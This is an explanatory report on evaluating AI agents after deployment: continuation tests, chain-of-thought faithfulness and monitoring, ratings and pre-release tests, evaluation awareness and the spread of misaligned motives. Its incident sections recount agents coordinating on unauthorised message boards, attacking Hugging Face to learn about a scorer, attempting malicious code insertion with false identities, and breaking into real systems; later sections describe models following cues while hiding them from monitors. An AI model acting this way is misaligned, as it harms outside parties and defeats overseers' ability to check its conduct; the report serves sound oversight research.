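Most safety tests begin with an empty history. A continuation test instead gives the model a history in which a step has gone wrong and records what it does next. Researchers usually generate a realistic transcript with a model, cut it off after the bad step, and present what remains to the tested model as its own work.

Suppose the transcript shows the coding agent disabling a failed refund test, and the new request is to finish the release and report on its condition. The agent continues the problem if it leaves the test disabled and reports that everything passes. It corrects the problem if it turns the test back on, and flags the problem if it tells the engineer what happened. A tester should record correction and flagging separately, because an agent that fixes this release without saying so leaves the engineer unaware that earlier releases may have the same fault.

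The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built a continuation test that puts a model into a simulated research project where sabotage of AI research has already begun. The researchers measure how often the model continues the sabotage, and have found that advanced models sometimes do. They also look for cases where the model's reasoning doesn't match its actions, and for signs that it recognises the test or the planted history.

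A continuation test needs two controls. The first is the same transcript without the bad step, which shows how often the agent would have disabled the test anyway. The second puts the disabled test in the repository but not in the agent's history, which shows whether the agent treats its own apparent actions differently from an inherited file. The engineer can also put the same fault in a summary, a saved note or another agent's message and compare the effects.

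If none of 60 transcripts leads to continuation, the true rate for similar cases could still be almost 5%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. The rate may also be higher in real use if the model behaved better because it recognised some of the histories as artificial. A model might instead continue an artificial story because it thinks it is role-playing. Transcripts from the retailer's own faulty sessions would reduce both problems.

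Even a low rate can matter when many sessions read the same text. Let m be the number of later sessions that read a bad instruction, and let c be the share of them that follow it and pass it on to as many new sessions. Each affected session then produces on average

R = m × c

further affected sessions. If 300 sessions read the instruction and 5% follow it and pass it on, R is 15. If only ten read it, R is 0.5 and the problem tends to die out. These values are assumed, and R changes once most of the agents have read the same text. The calculation still shows why the inventory has to record how long a text lasts and how many sessions read it.

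### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how this happened. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with a Redwood Research employee at OpenAI's offices for six days, analysing about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

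OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of security exercises. The exercise writers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises cannot be solved in the permitted way. Agents with impossible exercises began to look for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they all installed software from the same server. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but this server did not separate its users. One agent used it to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there, and about 1,200 eventually took part. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

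The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises. But they had read the paper that describes the exercises and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Their false assumption helped to keep them trying for days to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer.

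More than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack soon joined it. An AI system classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having received an assignment from another agent or taken a share of the work, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. METR did not check these labels closely. One agent noted that the attack was outside its permitted scope, but continued because its task was impossible and it saw "peers doing it".

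Agents also occasionally restrained each other through the board. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

The message board clearly influenced what agents did. Their transcripts show them reading messages, accepting assignments and reusing other agents' work. METR sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. It's much less clear how many would have attacked an outside company without the board. METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board, and agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for it. A proper comparison would give the same tasks to agents with and without access to the board.

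Inherited messages also cannot account for the message board itself. OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July and erased earlier agents' messages, yet by 8 July new agents were exchanging messages on the new server. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Training may have given them this tendency, but METR's investigation did not cover training.

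The message board also shows why two agents doing the same thing is weak evidence that one influenced the other. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent found the main board too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent later looked at an existing mailbox, reasoned that it was useful and copied the idea. The evidence of influence is strong only for the third agent, because its transcript records both the reading and the reasoning.

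### The UK institute's cyber tests, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Incident Report* describes a test from the same month, in which the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

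Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference suggests that the model mattered as well as its surroundings. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Nine in 43 may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour without help from an earlier run.

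The instructions also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything needed to solve the task properly.

The role of compaction is less certain. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, notes that long-running agents compact their contexts into summaries written by a model. In the UK runs, these summaries may have carried false assumptions into later contexts and helped the behaviour continue. But an agent could also have reread the mistaken task prompt after compaction and reached the same false conclusion again. To separate these explanations, the institute could restart a run from the original summary and from one with the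 false assumption corrected, testing each with both the mistaken prompt and a corrected one.

It's also unclear what the agents believed about their targets. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but reports that the agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. NeuralTrust reads the same reasoning as evidence that the agent recognised real targets and carried on. AISI calls its analysis mixed and unfinished. An assumption that the developers were fictional could have affected many later actions if it passed from one summary to the next, but nobody has shown that it did.

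### Grok's conduct on X, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that answers users' posts on the social network X, published antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Its developer, xAI, apologized publicly four days later and said that a software update, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, the update did not involve the underlying language model, but it made Grok more susceptible to extremist views in users' posts.

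Grok had been answering people on X for months, so exposure to posts can't by itself explain why the behaviour started that day. The instructions had just changed, which is a better explanation. The posts probably supplied much of the content, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread has different effects in a friendly thread and a hateful one. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between harmful documents and a request to continue their style.

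Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed. xAI said it had identified the responsible lines through experiments, but it didn't publish rates. It had also changed the instructions a few days earlier, adding a line that encouraged well-supported but politically incorrect claims. The task mix may have shifted too, if users began provoking Grok after seeing its first offensive replies.

A test with four conditions could separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the posts. The tester would give the model matched hostile and neutral threads under both the old and new instructions, keeping the weights and settings fixed. As in the test of message roles, the tester would then take the change in the rate of hateful replies in hostile threads and subtract the change in neutral ones.

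Suppose switching from the old instructions to the new ones raised the rate from 1% to 21% in hostile threads and from 0% to 2% in neutral ones. The increases would be 20 points and 2 points, so the interaction would be 18 points. If both rates had risen by 20 points, the interaction would be zero, and the new instructions would be a problem regardless of what users had posted.

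## Finding cues the model follows but does not report

Many models now write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they answer, but a detail can change a decision without appearing there. A manager who looks for that detail by reading the reasoning, or by having another model read it, may therefore miss it. Reading the reasoning would still be quicker than a four-condition test like the one proposed for Grok, which takes many runs.

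Suppose a customer wants to return a coat on day 45 and adds that she has 80,000 followers on social media. The returns policy doesn't mention followers. The agent grants the refund, but would have refused it without the remark.

### Four explanations for the same refund

- The model doesn't represent the remark as guidance. The extra words tip the calculation towards a refund, but nothing in the model's internal state treats the followers as a reason for one.
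- The model uses the remark as a reason, but its written reasoning omits it and cites only the policy.
- The written reasoning mentions the followers and dismisses them as irrelevant, although they changed the decision.
- The written reasoning correctly gives the followers as a reason for the refund.

The model might give a refund with the remark about followers, refuse one without it, and never mention followers in its reasoning. These outputs can't show whether the model used the followers as a reason without reporting it, or never represented them as a reason. The two cases may call for different remedies, since an instruction to disclose every reason can only help in the first.

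Separating the two requires evidence from inside the model, and little exists. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that none of the behavioural studies it reviews examined internal representations. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) includes a small test using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether they carry a cue's effect. Across 30 usable traces, the measured effect had almost no correlation with whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue (r = 0.006), but the sample was too small to rule out a real relationship.

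A mention of the cue is also hard to interpret. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), which covers models that read both images and text, responses that acknowledged a cue were less likely to resist it in 11 of 12 conditions. But removing one model from the analysis reversed this relationship in six of the 12. A tester therefore can't conclude that a model followed a cue just because the response mentions it, or that the model resisted the cue just because the response dismisses it.

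### Running the same case with and without the cue

The basic test starts with the decision. The tester runs each case with and without the cue, counts the decisions that changed in the cue's direction, and then counts how many of those changes the reasoning acknowledges:

influence rate = changed decisions / all cases

acknowledgement rate = acknowledged changes / changed decisions

unreported influence = influence rate × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

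In this example with invented counts, a tester runs 200 late returns with and without the remark about followers. Without it, the agent refuses 160. With it, 24 of those refusals become refunds, and in 9 of the 24 the agent cites the followers in its reasoning. The influence rate is 24/200, or 12%, and the acknowledgement rate is 9/24, or 37.5%. Unreported influence is 15/200, or 7.5%.

Some of the 24 decisions may have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to report. If the tester runs the version without the remark a second time and 6 of the 160 refusals become refunds, about 6 of the 24 changes would probably have happened anyway. Subtracting them raises the acknowledgement rate to about 9/18, or 50%, and lowers unreported influence to about 4.5%. Without this correction, the test would overstate how often the model's reasoning omits the remark's influence.

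The test also covers only the cues the tester thinks of. The tester can get ideas from the source inventory and from comparing similar returns that led to different decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues developed a method that automatically searches for details that change a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning.

### How often models acknowledge different cues

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a cue, then again with each of six cues pointing to the same wrong answer. A cue counted as influential only if the model switched to that answer. The average influence rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

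Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged a cue. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, software searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
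|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth cue moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers, and neither method could classify it properly because it added no text.

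The professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgement rate by one method and the second lowest by the other. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then dismisses the opinion. The retailer should therefore write down what counts as an acknowledgement before comparing models or cues. The wording of the cues also matters. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while Yanda Chen and colleagues had found 39% in 2025. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit cues in the later test.

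The final answers that customers see acknowledge the cue less often than the reasoning does. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the cue in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes some answers that consist of a single letter, which leaves no room for reasons, and others that give an invented justification based on the subject matter.

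Asking the model afterwards may not help either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into three models' reasoning for leaving an obvious item off a list, such as Einstein from the five greatest scientists. They then asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reason was hatred of humans, the models disclosed it in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases. For a milder reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups' use of Einstein's name, the rates were 14.2% to 70.9%. When the models didn't disclose the inserted reason, they mostly gave unrelated explanations.

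These rates appear to include lists that still contained the item, so the disclosure rate among lists that omitted it may be higher. For DeepSeek-R1 and the milder reasons, it could be as high as 63% rather than the reported 35.3%. In a small comparison, the models attributed the omission to the user when the same hint appeared in the user's message. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model discloses about its own earlier reasoning than of what it discloses about a customer's remark.

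### Preferences in messages and tool results

The retailer's agent gets much of its information from order lookups and customer records. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' reporting of a cue depends on its source. They gave 15 open-weight models questions where a user's preferences could influence the answer. One was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context showed whether the user was liberal or conservative.

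The cue was either explicit (a short summary of the user's views) or implicit (raw emails, chat messages, notes or browsing history that implied the same views). The researchers placed identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning contained an explicit decision to adapt the answer to the preference, so mentioning the preference wasn't enough.

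All 15 models acknowledged the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when it was implicit. Unreported adoption, the share of all cued answers that followed the preference without acknowledging the decision, was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results on every model. It was also higher for implicit cues in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Misreading doesn't seem to explain these differences. When the researchers asked 11 of the models directly which side each text favoured, every model was right more than 80% of the time. This shows that the models could interpret the cue, but not that they represented it as guidance while answering.

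Coincidence might explain part of the gap. An answer counted as following the cue if it took the user's side and the matched answer without the cue took no firm position, but some answers may have taken that side by chance. If cues in tool results move fewer answers, a larger share of the answers counted would be coincidences, with no influence to acknowledge. The study's controls reduce this problem but don't remove it.

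Gema and colleagues also tested whether a monitor, a second model that reads transcripts, could detect answers that followed a preference. They measured the probability that the monitor scores a random transcript where the model followed the cue above a random one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. GPT-5.6-Luna reached only 0.71 to 0.73, depending on the kind of cue. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer raised this probability by 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in user messages and had no clear effect for cues in tool results. Across 32 combinations of model and cue type, GPT-5.6-Luna did worse where unreported adoption was higher (r = −0.54). The correlation was stronger for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor (r = −0.78).

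Two changes to the system prompt did not reliably help. One was an instruction to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unreported adoption between tool results and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. For four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that unreported adoption rose for user messages, which is no improvement. The other was a statement that a monitoring system would review the model's reasoning, which changed the gap by at most 7 points.

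Asking for more reasoning reduced unreported adoption on both GPT-OSS models but not consistently on the others. The GPT-OSS answers still followed the preferences about as often as before, but the longer reasoning contained more acknowledgements of them. The retailer should measure how often its agent follows a cue separately from how often it reports doing so, since an agent that openly gives refunds to people with many followers is still breaking the policy.

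### Passing remarks and patterns across examples

In most tests of monitoring, the prompt tells the model to hide something or gives it a reason to. The customer with 80,000 followers did neither. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) compared the two situations on the same tasks with seven reasoning models. In one version, the prompt mentioned an irrelevant detail in passing. In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. A GPT-5 monitor was told which detail to look for and checked the reasoning for signs of its influence.

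| Share of changed decisions that the monitor detected | Passing remark or pattern | Instruction to use the detail and hide it | Passing remark, with a prompt to focus on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as an airline | 16% | 62% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, poems, job candidates and patients | 57% | 68% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions | 19% | 60% | not tested |
| Choice of a programming library | 93% | 94% | 57% |

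Telling the models to hide an influence made it easier to find in three of the four tasks, because they often repeated the instruction in their reasoning. But part of the difference comes from false alarms. In the everyday choices, the monitor flagged 39% of unchanged decisions after an instruction to hide, compared with 3% after a passing remark. On a measure that penalises false alarms, the difference for ratings almost disappeared.

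The researchers put 8 or 16 worked examples before each exam question, with no remark, and arranged the options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The reasoning in the examples never mentioned position. This pattern changed 10% to 34% of the answers, depending on the model and format. The monitor found signs of the pattern in 75% of these changes for Grok 3 Mini, but in only 5% for the other models.

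It's especially plausible here that a model continues the pattern without representing it as guidance, because no sentence in the context states it. The models also got most of these questions wrong when there was no pattern, so some of the changes may have been chance. For the retailer, the equivalent would be twenty refunds in one session that all happen to involve coats. No sentence in that session would look suspicious, so the tester has to shuffle or replace the examples and compare the decisions.

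The prompts in the last column resemble advice that a careful developer might add. For the everyday choices, one was an instruction to concentrate on price, timing, convenience and features rather than background details. The models changed their decisions almost as often as before, but the monitor detected only 5% of the changes. A similar line in the retailer's prompt might stop the agent from mentioning followers in its reasoning, even though they still affected refunds. The manager could then read the cleaner explanations and think the problem was solved.

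A better monitor might catch some of these cases, but combining the verdicts of five monitor set-ups raised detection for everyday choices only from 16% to 27%, which suggests the reasoning often contained little to find. Two qualifications apply to individual models. Claude's developer provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the monitor may have missed details in the full text. People who checked 120 cases disagreed with the monitor on 14, mostly where the reasoning discussed a detail and then dismissed it.

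### Whether harder tasks reveal more

One objection is that the tasks were too easy. A model can copy an answer from a metadata tag or favour an airline without working anything out in writing, so its written reasoning is optional. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a model can't follow a cue without intermediate steps, it has to write those steps down, and a monitor can read them. On this view, a model's failure to mention a cue on an easy task is weak evidence that it could hide a long and complicated plan.

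Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this argument on 11 models. A simple cue stated a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while a complex cue gave a rule that the model had to use to calculate the wrong answer. They took the share of answers that followed the cue without acknowledging it, and subtracted the share that matched the wrong answer without a cue. The difference was 3 to 38 percentage points for simple cues, and fell close to zero on most models for complex cues. It was still 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex cue. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues often but almost always acknowledged them.

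The drop may have occurred because some models couldn't decode the complex cue, or were less willing to follow it after working through it. It therefore doesn't show that the models had to disclose the cue whenever they followed it. The models also often acknowledged cues they could have decoded without writing anything. That is encouraging, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that this voluntary reporting might disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

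In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's version, the model could connect an airline to a scandal only by tracing a chain of company ownership scattered through the prompt. Requiring this reasoning raised detection from 12% to 51% on the details that the researchers could convert into such chains, but the monitor still missed about half of the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed written reasoning only once the chains reached 15 links, while several other models needed it at six. A task that makes one model write out its steps may therefore not work on its successor.

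Even necessary reasoning can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to maths problems, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. Easier problem sets had fewer solutions with any step that mattered, which supports the reply about easy tasks. But in one solution, two steps both began with a suspected error, and one left the chance of the final answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Models that judged the steps from their text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

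The retailer can take little reassurance about refunds from the argument about hard tasks, because deciding a refund is easy. The agent can respond to a remark about followers without any intermediate steps, so if its reasoning doesn't mention followers, that is weak evidence that they had no effect. The coding agent's longer tasks may be different, and an engineer can check by running a sample of them with and without written reasoning. If the agent succeeds about as often without it, she shouldn't rely on the reasoning to reveal what influenced the code.

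## What ratings and pre-release tests leave out

A manager who can't rely on the agent's written reasoning usually still has customers' ratings of its replies and results from the supplier's pre-release tests. Both are useful, but neither would show the retailer that the October note had changed refunds in December.

### How often people rate replies

Google's internal coding assistant shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of its use by 372 developers, covering about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. The developers rated about 200 turns (0.6%), and only 2% of conversations contained any rating.

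People who rate replies aren't a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Claude, cautions that the ratings may therefore over-represent very good and very bad exchanges. Small errors, such as a slightly too generous refund, may be under-represented. MIT News reported in 2026 that removing a tiny fraction of crowdsourced ratings can change which model ranks first.

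Feedback buttons also limit what people can report. *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that ChatGPT's interface encouraged simple, individual feedback on performance and discouraged discussion among users. Each customer sees only their own refund, so no one clicking a button can report that refunds have been rising since October.

Nam and her co-authors used a language model to classify the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages. It found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, most of it negative, and agreed with human labels in 75% of a hand-checked sample. Even a perfect classifier would measure satisfaction rather than correctness, because a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

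Estimates of how much feedback these messages contain depend on what counts as feedback. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and classed about 82% of follow-ups as neutral and 17% as negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. It counted rephrased requests and questions about missing details as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference.

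Software misses much of this feedback. With the researchers' improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Some users also praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, so the feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. *WildReward* reports the opposite error, in which users complain about correct refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies that Liu, Zhang and Choi sampled, so such complaints may matter little in general chat. They matter more for late returns, where refusal is often correct.

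### What a rating is attached to

Suppose the retailer's agent receives 20,000 late-return requests a month. The mix of cases stays the same, but refunds rise from 2,000 in September to 6,000 in December, so the extra 4,000 break the policy. Assume that 0.3% of refunded customers click thumbs-up, 0.6% of refused customers click thumbs-down, and nobody else leaves a rating.

| | September | December |
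|---|---|---|
| Refunds granted | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 6 | 18 |
| Thumbs-down | 108 | 84 |
| Positive share of ratings | 5% | 18% |

These counts are invented, though the overall rating rate is close to Google's. The positive share more than triples because the agent breaks the policy more often. More ratings would make the 18% more precise but would not correct the mistake.

Expert reviewers would avoid this problem by marking the improper refunds as wrong, but their labels on the replies wouldn't identify what in the context caused them. Two refund messages can be identical even when one results from the policy and the other from October's note. Saving the full context with each label helps, but only a rerun without the note can show whether the note caused the refund.

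An overseer's choice of tasks leaves even less of a record. Suppose that in November the retailer moves parcel-tracking questions to a web page, so the agent now receives mostly disputed returns. The change appears in a routing rule and perhaps a ticket, but not in the feedback database, because nobody has judged an output. Nobody thinks of the change as guidance to the agent, yet the new mix determines which cases fill its sessions and memory.

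Instead of relying on ratings, companies can track completed tasks, returning customers and other measures of use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such measures show whether a system meets its owner's goals, but point out that its users may need something else, such as a way to check an answer. The measures can also miss what the owner wants. For example, the retailer's "disputes closed" figure would improve with every improper refund.

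### What a clean test result covers

A test before release has an advantage over ratings, since the tester chooses the cases and knows the right answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result with no failures is worth. If a model fails on a share p of prompts like those in the test, and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

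P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a 1% failure rate and almost no evidence against a 0.01% rate. To put this in terms of belief, Kaur compares a failure rate of p with a rate half as large. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

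Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, Λ is about 0.07 when p is 1%, so the odds of the higher rate fall about fourteenfold. When p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about 23%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can support claims about common faults, and argues against dismissing them altogether.

Both formulas assume that the test prompts resemble those in deployment. Suppose the agent wrongly grants 0.2% of late returns with an empty memory and 15% when October's note is in its context. A supplier that tests 500 late returns with an empty memory will see one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the software later retrieves the note for 40% of late returns, the failure rate in the shop is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 15%, or about 6%. A larger test with an empty memory would only measure the 0.2% more precisely. Without an assumption linking the two sets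 of conditions, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries to see how much test prompts differ from deployment prompts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction in meaning or vocabulary, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19, but their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.056. Some of this gap is expected because requests about causing harm cover a narrower subject than everyday chat. The real queries represent ordinary use, and Kaur doesn't claim that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. The comparison shows that these benchmarks can't stand in for ordinary traffic, the source of October's note.

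Test cases may also be less independent than their number suggests. If each group of m related cases has an average correlation of ρ within it, n cases carry roughly as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Kaur applies this to prompts written from shared templates, but it also fits an agent with memory. Suppose a tester runs ten late returns against each of 50 saved memories, with a correlation of 0.1. The 500 cases are then worth about 263. If she runs all 500 against a single memory, she can't estimate how much results vary between memories at all.

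### Naming the system that was tested

Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to tie each claim to the model, software and deployment conditions behind it. They distinguish evidence about a model's training, single replies, whole interactions, and a deployment with its users and oversight. Evidence of one kind doesn't automatically support claims of another kind.

The audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues suggests that adding real prompts won't close the gap by itself. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations, but it scores single responses. None of the 16 benchmarks they audited scored whether a reply helps the user check it, and only one even partly covered the user's control over how the model works. The audit's scoring scheme came largely from research on human-computer interaction, and they accept that another tradition would produce a different audit.

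For the retailer, a properly limited claim might read: "Model X, with version 14 of the returns prompt, an empty memory and simulated customers, granted no improper refunds in 500 late returns from September." If the cases are independent, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 0.6%. The manager can see that the claim doesn't cover the model when its memory is full in December.

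This makes suppliers harder to compare, because each customer's software differs. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing models within the same fixed software, which makes them comparable again. But in their experiment the same instruction helped one model and not another, so the retailer would still have to test the best-scoring model in its own shop.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Invented company names, unusually tidy files or a task with an obvious trap can suggest a test, and they work like any other cue in the context. The supplier measures the probability of an unsafe action when the surroundings look like a test, but the retailer needs to know the probability when they don't.

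A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get results that overstate how well it behaves otherwise. Kaur notes that this also undermines a common check on test quality, in which evaluators first try their procedure on a model known to have the fault they are looking for. If that model misbehaves openly, but the model under evaluation behaves well because it recognises the test, the procedure will miss more than the check suggests.

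The cue can also make behaviour worse if a model treats its surroundings as a simulation where its actions have no consequences. Anthropic studied this in 2026 after four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises whose prompts described a simulation without internet access. Researchers restarted the models partway through their transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them. With clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had already identified its target as a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked authorisation.

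A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor measure of how much that cue affects it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards the simulation explanation, which would let it continue the task. The customer's remark about her followers raises the same difficulty, except that in the simulation case the model reports a reason that may have had little effect.

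Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

Pre-release audits had not led Anthropic to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test, but thinks that building evaluations that represent a model's behaviour in deployment is still an open research problem.

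### Whether motives can change after release

A test that perfectly matched the first week of deployment might still be a poor predictor of how a model behaves in the tenth week. Alex Mallen argues this in the Redwood Research essay on risk reports, the documents in which developers assess how their models could cause serious harm. He is concerned about misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developer did not intend.

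Mallen considers a model that has largely benign motives but adopts harmful ones in rare situations, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. Pre-release tests probably won't include that situation. When it arises in deployment, the affected instance (one running copy of the model) can leave text that other instances read in a codebase, a memory file or a web page.

Long-term aims have an advantage in this process, because an instance with such an aim has a reason to pass it on. Spreading an aim during deployment may also require less skill than hiding bad motives throughout training and audits, which is the more familiar danger, because a model that acquires the aim only in deployment has nothing to hide during the audit.

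Mallen considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile behaviour, though still quite unlikely with current models. His main example of a trait that spread in deployment is Grok's conduct in July 2025, which is weak support because a change of instructions probably started it. The argument is worth testing even without a precedent, but it is still mostly about what could happen.

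### What companies' risk reports contain

Mallen found that most developers' documents didn't discuss this kind of spread during deployment. He names xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, though he credits OpenAI with providing more evidence on loss of control. Meta's report on Muse Spark combined its evidence into an overall assessment but also left it out.

Mallen's exception was Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the subject in section 5.5.3. Anthropic accepts that unusual information could trigger misalignment in one session, and that the model could then try to pass that information to other sessions. It argues that automated monitors or employees look at the text in the available channels, such as code and internal messages, so somebody would probably notice if a large piece of such information reached hundreds of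 instances within a few days. Anthropic applies this argument only to attacks that take days and to damage that people can reverse. It accepts that channels on the open internet are monitored less, but rates that risk as low because few people had access to the model.

Mallen largely agrees with this analysis but complains that it seems ad hoc, because the report's later assessments of overall risk don't refer to it. The report partly supports his complaint. Its overall assessment discusses misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and acknowledges that a new kind of software around the model could bring out previously unseen behaviour. But it treats this as a gap in the tests, and doesn't consider whether one affected instance could change the motives of others. Mallen wants Anthropic to add this spread as a separate risk pathway and to assess whether motives stay stable throughout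 a deployment.

Anthropic had already raised the subject before April. Its general risk report and its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, each have a section with the same title as section 5.5.3. Mallen's description of the Mythos report as the only exception therefore looks too strict.

In October 2025, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). By August 2026 it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change is evidence that earlier assessments were too favourable, but not that motives had spread from one instance to another.

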